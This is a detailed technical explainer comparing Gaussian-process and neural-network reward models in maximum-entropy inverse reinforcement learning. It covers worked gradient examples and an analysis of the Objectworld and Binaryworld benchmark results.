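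Here $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ covers as many modelled paths as there are demonstrations. The planning factor depends on the current rewards but not on how the network computed them. The backpropagation factor depends only on the network, so any other differentiable function can replace the network without changes to the planning code. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces it with a reward based on the distance between a state's features and the learned parameters.

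Linear MaxEnt IRL is the one-layer case. If $r(s) = \theta^\top f(s)$, then $\partial r(s)/\partial\theta$ is the feature vector $f(s)$, and the gradient becomes the demonstrated feature totals minus the expected ones, which is the gradient Ziebart and colleagues used in 2008. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that a network with a single linear output, connected to all the features and with zero bias, reproduces the older method exactly. Hidden layers add more factors to the chain rule.

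When moves can slip at random, the formula is only approximate for a finite set of demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer derive the same gradient for the causal-entropy model with any differentiable reward, but they have to assume that transitions occur in the demonstrations as often as their true probabilities imply. Suppose the walker has only one available move, which leads to cell A nine times in ten and to cell B otherwise, and the single demonstration happens to slip to B. The action has likelihood 1 under any reward, so the demonstration provides no evidence about the reward. But the difference in counts is +0.9 at B and -0.9 at A, so the update raises the reward of B. These errors average out over many demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues had already noted that removing this source of variance would make better use of limited data.

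Gleave and Toyer show that, with discounting, the difference in counts is still the right gradient if visits and action log-probabilities at time $t$ are both weighted by $\gamma^t$. The likelihood in GPIRL discounts future rewards within $Q$ and $V$ but weights all demonstrated actions equally, so its gradient is not exactly a difference in discounted counts.

### A fit with two exits

A walker stands at a start cell with two exits. Exit A has a feature value of $x = 1$ and exit B has $x = 2$. In ten demonstrations, the walker leaves by A eight times and by B twice. The reward is a network with one hidden unit, no biases and two weights:

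$$r = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w x), \qquad v = 0, \; w = 1 \text{ at the start}$$

Both exits begin with a reward of 0, so the model predicts five departures by each. The error signal is $8 - 5 = +3$ at A and $2 - 5 = -3$ at B. It is 0 at the start cell because both the real and the modelled walker visit that cell once per path.

The derivative of the reward with respect to $v$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, which is 1 at A and 2 at B, so the gradient in $v$ is $3 \times 1 - 3 \times 2 = -3$. For positive $w$, the derivative with respect to $w$ is $vx$, which is zero at both exits because $v$ is zero, so $w$ does not change on this step. With a step size of 0.1, $v$ becomes -0.3. The rewards are then -0.3 at A and -0.6 at B, and the probability of leaving by A rises to $1/(1 + e^{-0.3}) = 0.574$.

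Repeating the procedure without weight decay gives:

| Updates | $v$ | $w$ | Probability of A | Error at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | +3.00 |
| 1 | -0.300 | 1 | 0.574 | +2.26 |
| 2 | -0.526 | 1.068 | 0.637 | +1.63 |
| 3 | -0.700 | 1.153 | 0.692 | +1.08 |
| 10 | -1.011 | 1.360 | 0.798 | +0.02 |

The second update also changes $w$, since $v$ is no longer zero. Training ends when the model's probability of A matches the demonstrated 0.8. The odds are then 4 to 1, so $r_A - r_B = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The log-likelihood of the ten demonstrations has risen from -6.93 to -5.00. It can't reach zero because the walker did not always choose the same exit.

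Demonstrations of these two exits determine only the difference between the two rewards. Because the network's reward at B is always twice its reward at A, that difference fixes the rewards at about -1.39 for A and -2.77 for B. The weights are not determined, since any positive $w$ and negative $v$ with a product of $-\ln 4$ give the same rewards, for example $w = 1$ with $v = -1.39$ or $w = 2$ with $v = -0.69$.

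Among these solutions, weight decay favours weights of equal size, which have the smallest sum of squares for a given product. It also shrinks the product. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the optimum has $w \approx 1.05$ and $v \approx -1.05$, the difference in reward is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and the predicted probability of A is 0.75 instead of 0.80. With 100 demonstrations in the same proportions, the probability would be 0.795, because the prior matters less as demonstrations accumulate.

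The starting point can matter more than the prior. If $w$ had started at -1, the hidden unit's input would have been -1 at A and -2 at B, and its output would have been zero for both. The unit's slope is also zero at those inputs, so both gradients vanish and the reward stays at zero however many demonstrations there are. Fitting a linear reward to the same data is a convex problem, so any starting point leads to the right answer. Larger networks are less likely to stall completely, because some units will usually be active, but their objective is still not convex. Wulfmeier and colleagues dealt with this in 2015 by using a small number of random restarts, much as Levine and colleagues had done for GPIRL.

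### What changes from GPIRL

GPIRL and Deep MaxEnt IRL use the same model of an imperfect expert, apart from the choice of discount factor. The objectives differ in how they compute the reward and in what they add to the log-likelihood:

$$\text{GPIRL:} \quad \log P(D \mid r = K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}u) + \log P(u, \text{kernel settings})$$

$$\text{Deep MaxEnt IRL:} \quad \log P(D \mid r = g(f, \theta)) + \log P(\theta)$$

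Let $e$ be the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the state rewards, which is the difference in visits in the undiscounted case. By the chain rule, the gradient for GPIRL's stored rewards $u$ is $K_{uu}^{-1}K_{ur}\,e - K_{uu}^{-1}u$. For a network with weight decay, it is $J^\top e - \lambda\theta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of every state's reward with respect to every weight. In both, the first term converts $e$ into a gradient for the parameters, and the second pulls the parameters towards zero.

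For fixed kernel settings, the GP's matrix $K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}$ stays the same as the stored rewards change, while a network's $J$ changes with every update. The network can therefore learn to treat two cells as alike even if many of their features differ, or as unlike even if only one does. However, it starts with no explicit specification of which states should have similar rewards. It has to learn this from the demonstrations, and its architecture and initial weights can also bias what it learns.

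The two methods also control complexity differently. Weight decay has no equivalent of the complexity penalty in GPIRL's marginal likelihood, and it does not choose the number of layers or units. Wulfmeier and colleagues instead fitted networks to some of the demonstrations and checked how probable the rest were under the learned reward. A network that is too large will overfit the demonstrations used for fitting and do worse on the others. Holding out demonstrations leaves fewer for fitting, which matters when there are only a handful.

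### From separate cells to neighbourhoods

The July 2015 version of the method used a small fully connected network, in which every unit receives the outputs of all units in the previous layer. Wulfmeier and colleagues tried several architectures and found two hidden layers of three units each sufficient for all their tasks. With two input features and a bias for each unit, this network has 25 adjustable numbers. Its hidden units applied a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that GPIRL used to warp features. The network was trained with conjugate gradient descent, which combines the current gradient with earlier search directions so that new steps do not undo earlier progress.

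The final version of March 2016, by then titled *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the two hidden layers for the standard benchmarks but switched to ReLU units and the AdaGrad optimiser. AdaGrad gives each weight its own step size, which shrinks faster for weights that have had large gradients. A sigmoid has a slope of at most 0.25, so during backpropagation two sigmoid layers shrink the error signal by a factor of at least 16, before the weights scale it up or down. An active ReLU has a slope of 1, but an inactive one has a slope of 0 and blocks the error signal, which is how the two-exit fit could stall.

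| | July 2015 | March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | two, with three units each | two for given features |
| Nonlinear function | sigmoid | ReLU |
| Optimiser | conjugate gradient | AdaGrad |
| Spatial features | left for future work | learned with wider filters |

The final version also describes the network as fully convolutional. The grid then works like an image in which each feature is a channel, as red, green and blue are in a photograph. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the grid. The network outputs a reward for each cell and can process a grid of any size.

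A network made only of width-one filters computes each cell's reward from that cell's own features, which is equivalent to running the same small fully connected network separately on each cell. Wulfmeier used this restriction on the standard benchmarks to allow a direct comparison with GPIRL and the other methods, which use only the features of each state. Any information about the surroundings must already be in those features. For example, someone must have decided that the distance to the nearest fire matters and computed it for every cell.

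Wider filters can learn some of the spatial features that would otherwise be supplied by hand. Suppose the only input is a map with a 1 in each cell that contains a fire and a 0 elsewhere. A 3 by 3 filter with all nine weights equal to 1 counts the fires in a cell and its eight neighbours. With other weights, it could respond only to a fire on the left. The gradient formula is the same as before, except that the error at one cell now also adjusts the weights that apply to its neighbours. If the walker keeps going to cells beside a fire, the filter can learn to assign those cells a higher reward without being given "beside a fire" as a feature.

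To test this, Wulfmeier replaced the hand-made features with maps of where the objects are, and used five layers, with 3 by 3 filters in the first two and 1 by 1 filters in the rest. Two layers of 3 by 3 filters cover a square of 5 by 5 cells, so by this count a cell's reward can depend on objects up to two cells away in each direction. Objectworld's rule uses a distance of three cells, which is one more than the filters cover, although the positions of other objects may help a little. For the same number of channels, a 3 by 3 filter also has nine times as many weights as a 1 by 1 filter, and Wulfmeier found that the network needed more demonstrations as a result.

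### One setting of the weights

Training returns a MAP estimate, which is a single setting of the weights and therefore gives one reward for each state. Because the objective is not convex, this estimate may be a local maximum of the posterior rather than the global one.

A single reward estimate can leave out a lot, as the two-exit walker shows. If we add a second hidden unit to the fitted network, the reward becomes $-1.39\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2)$. The new unit outputs zero at both A and B, so the demonstrations are equally probable for every value of $c$. With $c = 0$, a third exit at $x = 3$ has a reward of -4.16, and the model predicts that the walker will use it about 5% of the time. With $c = 4.16$, its reward is 0 and the prediction is 76%. Weight decay makes $c = 0$ the most probable value, so the trained network predicts 5%, with no indication that a reward predicting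 76% fits the ten demonstrations just as well.

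## How did the two kinds of model compare on objectworld, and with how much data?

Objectworld is the campfire problem on a bigger grid, with coloured objects in place of fires and buckets. Levine and colleagues built it in 2011 to test GPIRL, and researchers were still using it in October 2026.

### The rule and the distractors

The grid has 32 by 32 cells, and the agent can step in four directions or stay put. Three times in ten it moves in a different random direction instead. Objects lie at random on the grid, and each has an outer colour and an inner colour out of $C$ possible colours. Only two of the outer colours affect the reward, which is

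- positive within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2;
- negative within 3 cells of outer colour 1 only;
- zero everywhere else.

Colour 1 corresponds to the fire and colour 2 to the bucket. All inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors. Later versions of the benchmark place 50 objects on the grid. With two colours, roughly a tenth of the cells are then good, about a third are bad and the rest are neutral.

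The algorithms receive distances to coloured objects rather than the colours themselves. In the continuous version, each cell has $2C$ distances, one to the nearest object of each outer colour and one to the nearest of each inner colour. The discrete version turns each distance into 32 yes-or-no features of the form "less than $d$ cells away". With two colours, two of the four distances are irrelevant. With twelve colours, the most that Levine and colleagues tried, 22 of the 24 distances are irrelevant, and the discrete version has 768 features.

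### What GPIRL did with sixteen short paths

Levine and colleagues varied the number of eight-step demonstrations from 4 to 128, which gave the algorithms between 32 and 1,024 actions to learn from. With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one and also worked on new grids.

Linear MaxEnt IRL and FIRL also improved with more demonstrations, but stayed behind GPIRL throughout. FIRL assumes an optimal expert, and it learned an overly complicated reward that made the expert's mistakes the best moves. Adding a prior that favours sparse weights helped linear MaxEnt IRL, but the model still could not represent the conjunction. It did even worse on continuous features. A weighted sum of yes-or-no features can at least put a step at the right distance, whereas a weight on the distance itself can only produce a constant slope. With its warped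 kernel, GPIRL was about as accurate on distances as on yes-or-no features.

GPIRL's performance held up in a separate test with 32 demonstrations when the number of colours rose from two to twelve. Besides adding distractors, the extra colours may make good cells rarer. If the number of objects stays at 50, only about four have outer colour 1 when there are twelve colours, and only a handful of cells on the grid are good. Scores at two and twelve colours would then come from quite different tasks, although one can still compare the methods at any given number of colours.

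The benchmark suited GPIRL. Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and that they would expect linear MaxEnt IRL to do about as well as GPIRL if good features were already known. They also drew the demonstrations from the MaxEnt policy, which is the model of the expert that GPIRL and linear MaxEnt IRL assume but FIRL does not.

### The network catches up

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared Deep MaxEnt IRL, GPIRL and linear MaxEnt IRL on Objectworld in 2015, repeating each test eight times. GPIRL learned a good reward from a few demonstrations. Deep MaxEnt IRL did worse with so few, but matched GPIRL as the number of demonstrations grew. This held for both continuous and discrete features. Linear MaxEnt IRL never captured the reward rule well.

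They did not run BNP-FIRL on Objectworld but cite Choi and Kim's experiments, in which it performed at the same level as GPIRL. Any ranking of BNP-FIRL against the network on this benchmark is therefore indirect.

GPIRL's kernel is a likelier explanation for the network's slow start than the network's number of parameters. The kernel assumes that similar cells have similar rewards, which is mostly true on Objectworld, so GPIRL can learn about many cells from a single informative path. With two distances as inputs, the network has only 25 weights. GPIRL usually stores more values than that, because it keeps a reward for every state on the demonstrated paths.

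Both methods coped fairly well with distractors in a test with 64 demonstrations as the number of colours grew. But Wulfmeier and colleagues report in the July 2015 version of the paper that the network showed signs of overfitting on new grids when the features were continuous. They attribute this to the network using its capacity to fit noise from the distractors.

The distances to several colours identify a cell much as the distances to several landmarks would. If the expert often visits a cell that is 4 steps from green and 7 steps from purple, the network can learn to reward that combination. This works on the training grid, but when the objects are moved, the combination occurs somewhere else or nowhere. GPIRL's relevance weights guard against this, whereas weight decay does not single out the irrelevant features.

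In the final version, from March 2016, Wulfmeier and colleagues left out the distractor plots and described the network's extra overfitting as minimal. They had changed the network's units and optimiser by then, so the extra overfitting may really have decreased, but readers can't check this without the plots.

### Learning the distances as well

When the network received only maps of the objects and had to learn the spatial features itself, it needed more demonstrations, but its performance converged towards the level it had reached with ready-made features. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that it could not have exceeded that level, because the ready-made features are the distances that determine the true reward.

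The filters' 5 by 5 square falls one cell short of the rule's reach, but this makes little difference in practice. If distances are Euclidean, as they were in 2011, 29 positions lie within 3 cells of an object, counting the object's own cell, and the square contains 25 of them. The other four are exactly three cells away in the same row or column. If "within 3" means strictly less than 3, the square contains every position that matters. So the slower learning probably comes from the larger number of weights, as Wulfmeier and colleagues say, and not from the filters' shorter reach.

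The experiment also shows that GPIRL's good results with 16 paths in the earlier comparison depend on someone having computed the right distances beforehand. The number of demonstrations doesn't account for the knowledge that required.

### Stacking Gaussian processes

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) tested Deep GP IRL, which puts a GP layer that learns new features in front of the GP that computes the reward. On Objectworld with continuous features, it had a lower EVD than GPIRL on both the training grid and new grids. After 64 demonstrations, Deep GP IRL's reward map was close to the truth, while GPIRL's still looked noisy.

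On this benchmark, the advantage of Deep GP IRL became clear as the number of demonstrations rose, although Jin and colleagues present it as a way to learn complicated rewards from few demonstrations. The extra layer seems to have improved accuracy more than it reduced the number of demonstrations needed. They compared the method with GPIRL and several linear methods but not with a neural network, so the experiment does not show whether it learns from less data than Deep MaxEnt IRL.

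### Later reruns

Levine and colleagues published GPIRL's MATLAB code and their full results, which has made the method easy to rerun. Bui, Mai and Jaillet reran it with the original settings in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). With continuous features and more than 8 demonstrations, GPIRL was much better than linear MaxEnt IRL. With 8 or fewer, the two were about equal, so on this task GPIRL needs somewhere around ten short paths to outperform the linear model.

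MaxEnt IRL assumes the expert is equally random in every state. Bui and colleagues mainly tested the effect of letting the randomness vary by state and learning it from the demonstrations. This change improved GPIRL substantially with 8 or fewer demonstrations. With discrete features and fewer than 32 demonstrations, adding it to the linear method was enough to beat GPIRL, with or without the same change. In that setting, modeling the expert's mistakes better helped more than making the reward more flexible. Comparisons between GPs and networks leave out this effect because both normally use the plain MaxEnt model.

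*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) reports the most informative rerun of the network. The rerun used a small network with three units per hidden layer, much like the original, and paths of length 8 on a grid with 50 objects. Deep MaxEnt IRL generalised very well with 8 to 256 paths. At 512 paths, its EVD rose significantly and varied a lot between the five runs.

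More data should not make a well-fitted reward worse, so the poor result at 512 demonstrations probably comes from the optimisation. Kalweit and colleagues don't explain it, but one possible cause is the step size. If the code sums visit counts over all demonstrations, as the gradient formula does, the same mismatch produces an error signal 64 times as large with 512 demonstrations as with 8. A learning rate that suits 8 may then be far too high for 512. Whatever the cause, the network does not always catch up as demonstrations increase.

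The paper's own methods included two that store a separate reward for every state and action and use no features. These outperformed the network only above 256 paths, or about two recorded actions per cell, so even the network needed less data than a table of rewards. Linear MaxEnt IRL did poorly even with 1.7 million recorded moves, with an EVD of 11.58 against 0.09 for the better of the two tables. A variant that did only one step of planning per update had an EVD of 4.33, so the linear reward was not the only cause of the high EVD.

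*CWAE-IRL* (2019) ran someone else's public implementation of Deep MaxEnt IRL, unmodified, on a smaller, 10 by 10 grid. The network overestimated the reward in several places and tended to give negative rewards to states that the demonstrations barely covered. GPIRL's reward returns to zero for feature vectors unlike any of its inducing points, but a network has no such default. The rerun is only weak evidence that the network handles rarely visited states poorly, because it relies on comparing reward maps by eye, and two maps that look different can lead to the same behaviour.

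In October 2026, *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared Deep MaxEnt IRL with a much smaller reward function that had one learned parameter per feature. The test used 50 objects, 16 repeats and four transfer grids. Both hyperbolic versions had a lower expected value difference (EVD) than the network, and they also did better when the number of objects varied between 8 and 50.

The size of the network may have contributed to this result. The paper reports 1,601 parameters on another task with 15 features, which matches two hidden layers of 32 units. Wulfmeier's original design would have 64 parameters on that task. If the Objectworld network was equally wide, it was much larger than the 2015 experiments had required, and the extra size would hurt most with few demonstrations.

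None of these reruns includes both GPIRL and a neural network. The direct comparison still rests on the experiments by Wulfmeier and colleagues.

### Why the curves don't combine

It is tempting to take GPIRL's curve from one paper, the network's from another and Deep GP IRL's from a third, and to read off who needs how many demonstrations. The papers share a name for the benchmark but not the benchmark itself:

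| | Distances for $C$ colours | Source of noise | Where the reward is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | $2C$ | MaxEnt policy, and 30% of moves go astray | within 3 of colour 1 and 2 of colour 2 |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | $C$ | optimal policy, with 30% random actions | within 3 of colour 1 and 2 of colour 2 |
| Jin and colleagues | one per colour group | random policy and transitions | within 1 of red and 3 of blue |
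| *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | $2C$ | 30% random actions | within 3 of colour 1 and 2 of colour 2 |

With two colours, half of the distances in the 2011 test are distractors. The 2015 test has no inner colours, so with two colours it has no distractors. The curves that show the network catching up therefore come from the easiest setting in terms of irrelevant features.

The source of the noise matters because it affects which actions the demonstrations record. In 2011 the agent chose a sensible action and the ground sometimes carried it elsewhere, but the demonstrations still recorded the sensible choice. In 2015, as Wulfmeier and colleagues describe it, the expert itself acted at random 30% of the time, and the demonstrations recorded those random actions too. If the random action is equally likely to be any of the five, the expert takes the best one 76% of the time and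 each of the others 6% of the time. In the MaxEnt model, that ratio corresponds to a difference in value of $\ln(0.76/0.06) \approx 2.5$. To fit the demonstrations, the model needs this same difference in every cell, even where the choice of action makes little or no difference to the reward.

Jin and colleagues moved the thresholds, which changes how many cells are good and so how much value a bad policy can lose. The penalty for bad cells is -2 in Choi and Kim's paper and -1 in the 2026 paper. Kalweit and colleagues compute the EVD for stochastic policies, whereas Levine and colleagues use deterministic ones. The shaded bands around Levine and colleagues' curves show the standard error over eight repeats. Jin and colleagues shade the standard deviation, which for eight repeats would be 2.8 times as wide for the same results.

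GPIRL's results show how much the set-ups differ. In 2011, GPIRL matched the true reward from 16 demonstrations onwards, but in the experiments of Jin and colleagues, even with 64 demonstrations, it clearly left room for Deep GP IRL to improve on it.

### Do robots collect enough data anyway?

Wulfmeier and colleagues accept that their method needs somewhat more demonstrations than GPIRL on Objectworld, but argue that robots that keep learning for as long as they operate will collect plenty of data.

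That is reasonable for a task of this size, since few people would choose a reward model to save a few minutes of data collection. If the network needs 64 paths where GPIRL needs 16, it needs 384 more recorded actions. In the highway simulator that Kalweit and colleagues used, 1,000 samples correspond to about half an hour of driving, so 384 would take about 12 minutes.

Collecting more demonstrations is harder when the expert is not a robot's operator. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also includes a study of visitors walking around a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles, with 26 recorded paths, 18 of them used for training. Nobody can ask those visitors to return for more recordings. The hyperbolic reward, with 15 parameters, predicted paths better than the network, with 1,601, but the ranking is not very reliable because there were only four test paths.

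More demonstrations also don't always add variety. A delivery robot that drives down the same corridor a thousand times records many actions but learns almost nothing about the rest of the building. Adding more of the same demonstrations narrows the estimate in places the expert already visits, but the difference between a GP and a network matters most in places the expert doesn't visit.

Networks also need more data when they learn from raw inputs instead of hand-made distances, which is where they are most attractive. Wulfmeier and colleagues seem to have recognized this. In their conclusion, they say that robots supply enough data, but they also propose pretraining the wider filters on unlabelled inputs so that the network will need fewer demonstrations.

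## Why did Gaussian processes struggle on binaryworld when neural networks did not?

In Objectworld, the distances to two colours determine the reward, so a method only has to find the right two distances and their thresholds. Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced a second benchmark in 2015, Binaryworld, in which no single feature matters much and the reward depends on all of them together. Each cell of the grid is red or blue at random. A cell has nine yes-or-no features, which give its own colour and the colours of its eight neighbours. If $s$ is the number of blue cells among the nine, the reward is

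$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s = 4 \\ -1 & \text{if } s = 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Nine cells, each one of two colours, can form $2^9 = 512$ patterns. Four cells are blue in 126 of these patterns and five are blue in another 126, while the remaining 260 have a reward of zero. About one cell in four on a random grid therefore has a positive reward, so the walker can usually reach one within a step or two and stay there. As a result, a single demonstration visits only a few patterns.

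### How the four methods did

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared their network with GPIRL, BNP-FIRL and linear MaxEnt IRL, and the network clearly did best. After 128 demonstrations, its reward map closely matched the true one. GPIRL found the right reward for some patterns in the demonstrations but was inaccurate on patterns absent from them, and its map was too smooth overall. GPIRL needed many more demonstrations to do well.

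With wider filters, the network could also learn the rule from a plain map of the colours. As on Objectworld, it needed more demonstrations this way but came close to the accuracy it reached with ready-made features.

Linear MaxEnt IRL cannot represent this reward. The least-squares fit of a weighted sum to the 512 rewards adds 0.055 for each red cell and subtracts 0.055 for each blue one. A square of nine red cells then gets the highest reward, 0.49, although its true reward is zero, and a square with four blue cells gets only 0.055. Fitting to demonstrations would give somewhat different weights, but any weighted sum that treats the nine cells alike rises or falls steadily with the number of blue cells, so it cannot peak at four.

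Wulfmeier and colleagues found BNP-FIRL's low score more surprising, since it had matched GPIRL on Objectworld. Its rewards are weighted sums of logical conjunctions, which represent counts inefficiently. For example, "these four cells are blue and those five are red" matches only one of the 126 good patterns. Wulfmeier and colleagues write that an accurate reward would need 512 conjunctions, but 252 are enough, because a pattern that matches no conjunction gets a reward of zero anyway. Even 252 is very improbable under Choi and Kim's prior, which produces about three conjunctions on average with nine atomic features and $\alpha = 1$.

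### Similar patterns with opposite rewards

GPIRL struggled because of its kernel. All nine cells matter equally in Binaryworld, so suppose they have the same relevance weight $\lambda$. Ignoring the small noise term, the rewards of two patterns that differ in $d$ cells then have correlation $c^d$, where $c = e^{-\lambda/2}$.

A good pattern has four blue cells and five red ones. Changing any of the red cells to blue gives five blue cells and a reward of -1, and changing any of the blue cells to red gives three blue cells and a reward of 0. None of the nine patterns that differ by one cell is therefore good, and the nearest good patterns differ by two. Jin and colleagues likewise observe that patterns close together may have opposite rewards and patterns far apart may have the same one.

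The kernel can only represent positive correlations, so it predicts the wrong sign. Suppose GPIRL has stored the correct rewards of the nine neighbours but not that of the good pattern itself. At $c = 0.5$, each neighbour has a correlation of 0.5 with the pattern and 0.25 with every other neighbour. The predicted reward is

$$\frac{0.5 \times (-5)}{1 + 8 \times 0.25} \approx -0.83$$

when it should be +1. More data can make this worse. With the correct rewards of all 511 other patterns, the prediction is about -18.9, and it is negative for every value of $c$ between 0 and 1.

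GPIRL can reduce such errors by raising the relevance weights, which lowers $c$. At $c = 0.05$, the prediction from the nine neighbours is about -0.25, closer to the default of zero. But each stored reward then has almost no effect on other patterns, and the GP becomes a lookup table with 512 entries. This fits what Wulfmeier and colleagues observed, that GPIRL needs enough demonstrations to estimate the reward of every combination of features.

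Even with its automatic Occam's razor, the marginal likelihood is highest at $c = 0$, which is the lookup table. Given the true rewards of all 512 patterns and $\beta = 1$, the data-fit term is about -33,400 at $c = 0.5$ and -126 at $c = 0$. The complexity term favours $c = 0.5$, but only by 331. Adjusting $\beta$ and the nine weights separately changes these numbers, but the best score is still at $c = 0$.

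GPIRL's other prior, which favours small relevance weights, has the opposite effect. Reducing $c$ from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the log-probability under this prior by 9.7, and a handful of demonstrations may not provide enough evidence to offset that drop. This could partly explain why GPIRL's reward map was too smooth.

The warped kernel that Levine and colleagues designed to handle sharp steps in the reward would not help on binaryworld. A yes-or-no feature has only two values, so passing it through a sigmoid only changes the distance between them, which the kernel can already do by changing the feature's relevance weight.

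### A reward that is mostly parity

One can measure the mismatch by splitting the reward into parity functions. Each subset of the nine cells has a parity function, which is +1 if an even number of cells in the subset are blue and -1 if an odd number are. The function's degree is the number of cells in the subset. Any reward on the 512 patterns is a unique weighted sum of the 512 parity functions, and the squared weights add up to the average squared reward, called the energy.

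Each parity function's weight is the average, over all patterns, of the reward times that function. The parity function of all nine cells has the same sign as the reward wherever the reward is not zero, because four is even and five is odd, so its weight is $252/512 \approx 0.492$. The total energy is also $252/512$, so this function accounts for 49.2% of it. Even-degree parity functions have zero weight, because swapping all the colours reverses the sign of the reward but leaves these functions unchanged.

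The kernel gives each parity function a prior variance that depends only on its degree. Compared with a constant reward, a function of degree $k$ has its variance multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1-c}{1+c}\right)^k$$

At $c = 0.5$, this factor falls by two thirds with each additional degree:

| Degree | Number of functions | Share of the reward's energy | Factor at $c = 0.5$ | Share of prior variance |
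|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5.5% | 1/3 | 22.5% |
| 3 | 84 | 9.4% | 1/27 | 23.4% |
| 5 | 126 | 14.1% | 1/243 | 3.9% |
| 7 | 36 | 21.9% | 1/2,187 | 0.12% |
| 9 | 1 | 49.2% | 1/19,683 | 0.0004% |

The even degrees have the other half of the prior variance, but the reward has no even-degree terms. Degrees 7 and 9 make up 71% of the reward but only about 0.12% of the prior variance. A GP can still learn a function that its prior makes improbable, but it needs enough evidence to overcome the prior, which here means evidence about nearly every pattern. Lowering $c$ to 0.05 raises the factor for degree 9 to 0.41, but it also makes the GP behave like a lookup table.

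A weighted sum can capture only the 5.5% at degree 1, which also shows why linear MaxEnt IRL fails.

### Four units that use the count

The same reward is simple as a function of $s$. Four ReLU units represent it exactly:

$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-3) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-4) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-6)$$

At $s = 4$, only the first unit is active, and the reward is 1. At $s = 5$, the first two units give $2 - 3 = -1$. At $s = 6$, the first three give $3 - 6 + 3 = 0$, and the four terms sum to 0 for every larger $s$. Each unit sums the nine features with equal weights and subtracts a threshold, as an ordinary unit with a bias does, so nobody has to supply the count as a feature.

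The July 2015 network had sigmoid units, three in each hidden layer. Three are just enough if they are steep, because

$$r \approx \sigma\big(\kappa(s-3.5)\big) - 2\,\sigma\big(\kappa(s-4.5)\big) + \sigma\big(\kappa(s-5.5)\big)$$

becomes exact as the steepness $\kappa$ grows. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. With nine inputs, the whole network has 46 adjustable numbers, compared with 512 entries in a lookup table.

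All 126 good patterns have the same sum, so once the network's nine weights are roughly equal, it gives them all about the same reward, including those that never appeared in the demonstrations. It can therefore learn about the whole class from a few examples.

Training will not necessarily find such a network, even though one exists. The degree-1 part of the reward may help because it weights every cell equally. If the demonstrations cover the patterns fairly evenly, early updates push a unit's nine weights in the same direction, which is a first step towards a count. A reward equal to the nine-cell parity function alone would not help in this way, since no single cell would be correlated with it. Success on Binaryworld is therefore weaker evidence that networks can learn rewards that are pure parity or involve many more features.

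A GP would also do well on Binaryworld if it had the count as its feature. There are only ten possible counts, and 82% of cells have a count between 3 and 6, so a few paths would cover the most common counts. Even a kernel with no correlation between different counts would work, because the GP's default reward of zero is correct for eight of the ten counts and it would only have to learn the other two.

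Another option is to let the kernel learn the count. GPIRL compares patterns cell by cell, with one weight per feature:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i (x_i - x'_i)^2 \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \Big(\sum_i w_i (x_i - x'_i)\Big)^2$$

The second form also has nine weights. If they are all 1, it is the squared difference between two patterns' counts of blue cells. Two good patterns with no blue cell in common differ in eight cells, so in GPIRL at $c = 0.5$ their rewards have a correlation of $0.5^8 \approx 0.004$. With the second form the correlation is 1, because the two counts are equal.

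*A Variational Analysis of Kernel Learning with Learnable Linear Transformations* (2025) studies kernels of this more general kind, which transform the inputs linearly before comparing them. It includes problems with many inputs in which only a low-dimensional combination matters. The Binaryworld count is a one-dimensional case. Levine and colleagues themselves pointed out in 2011 that other kernels would suit other kinds of reward. The Binaryworld result is therefore evidence against GPIRL's kernel more than against GPs in general.

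### The general argument against local kernels

Wulfmeier and colleagues based their expectation that GPIRL would struggle with complicated rewards on an older argument about kernel methods, from Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*. Many such methods compute

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$$

where $K$ is the kernel, the $x_i$ are stored examples, and $\alpha_i$ and $b$ are numbers to be learned. GPIRL's reward has this form too, with $b = 0$ and the inducing points as the examples. Bengio and LeCun describe the kernels as template matchers. A Gaussian kernel is local: its value is large only when $x$ is close to the template $x_i$. A function with many separate ups and downs then needs many templates, even if a short rule describes it.

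Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux use parity as their standard example in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*. They prove that if the templates are patterns of $d$ bits and all Gaussians have the same width, getting the parity of every pattern right takes at least $2^{d-1}$ Gaussians, or 256 for nine bits.

To reproduce Binaryworld's reward exactly with equal relevance weights, GPIRL would need an inducing point at each of the 252 patterns with a nonzero reward. The kernel matrix of all 512 patterns is invertible, so only one set of coefficients reproduces the reward, and the coefficients for those 252 patterns are all nonzero.

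Bengio and colleagues also mention that a support vector machine, another kernel method, can fit its training patterns perfectly and still predict roughly the opposite of parity on test patterns. They call this an artefact of the problem's geometry that occurs only at certain training-set sizes. The prediction of -0.83 for a good pattern is the same kind of error.

The reward no longer needs 256 Gaussians if their centres can lie anywhere. Bengio and colleagues note that $d + 1$ are then enough for parity. In Binaryworld, one could place ten centres on the straight line from the all-red pattern to the all-blue one. The distance from such a centre to a pattern depends only on the pattern's count, so the ten Gaussians can reproduce any reward that depends only on the count. GPIRL cannot do this because it places its inducing points at the features of actual states. Free placement would save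 storage, but the kernel would still make this reward improbable under the prior.

The lower bounds also concern exact solutions, and Bengio and LeCun acknowledge that a simpler function may be close enough. An agent only needs to reach a nearby good cell and avoid the bad ones, so a reward map with many errors can still have a fairly low EVD.

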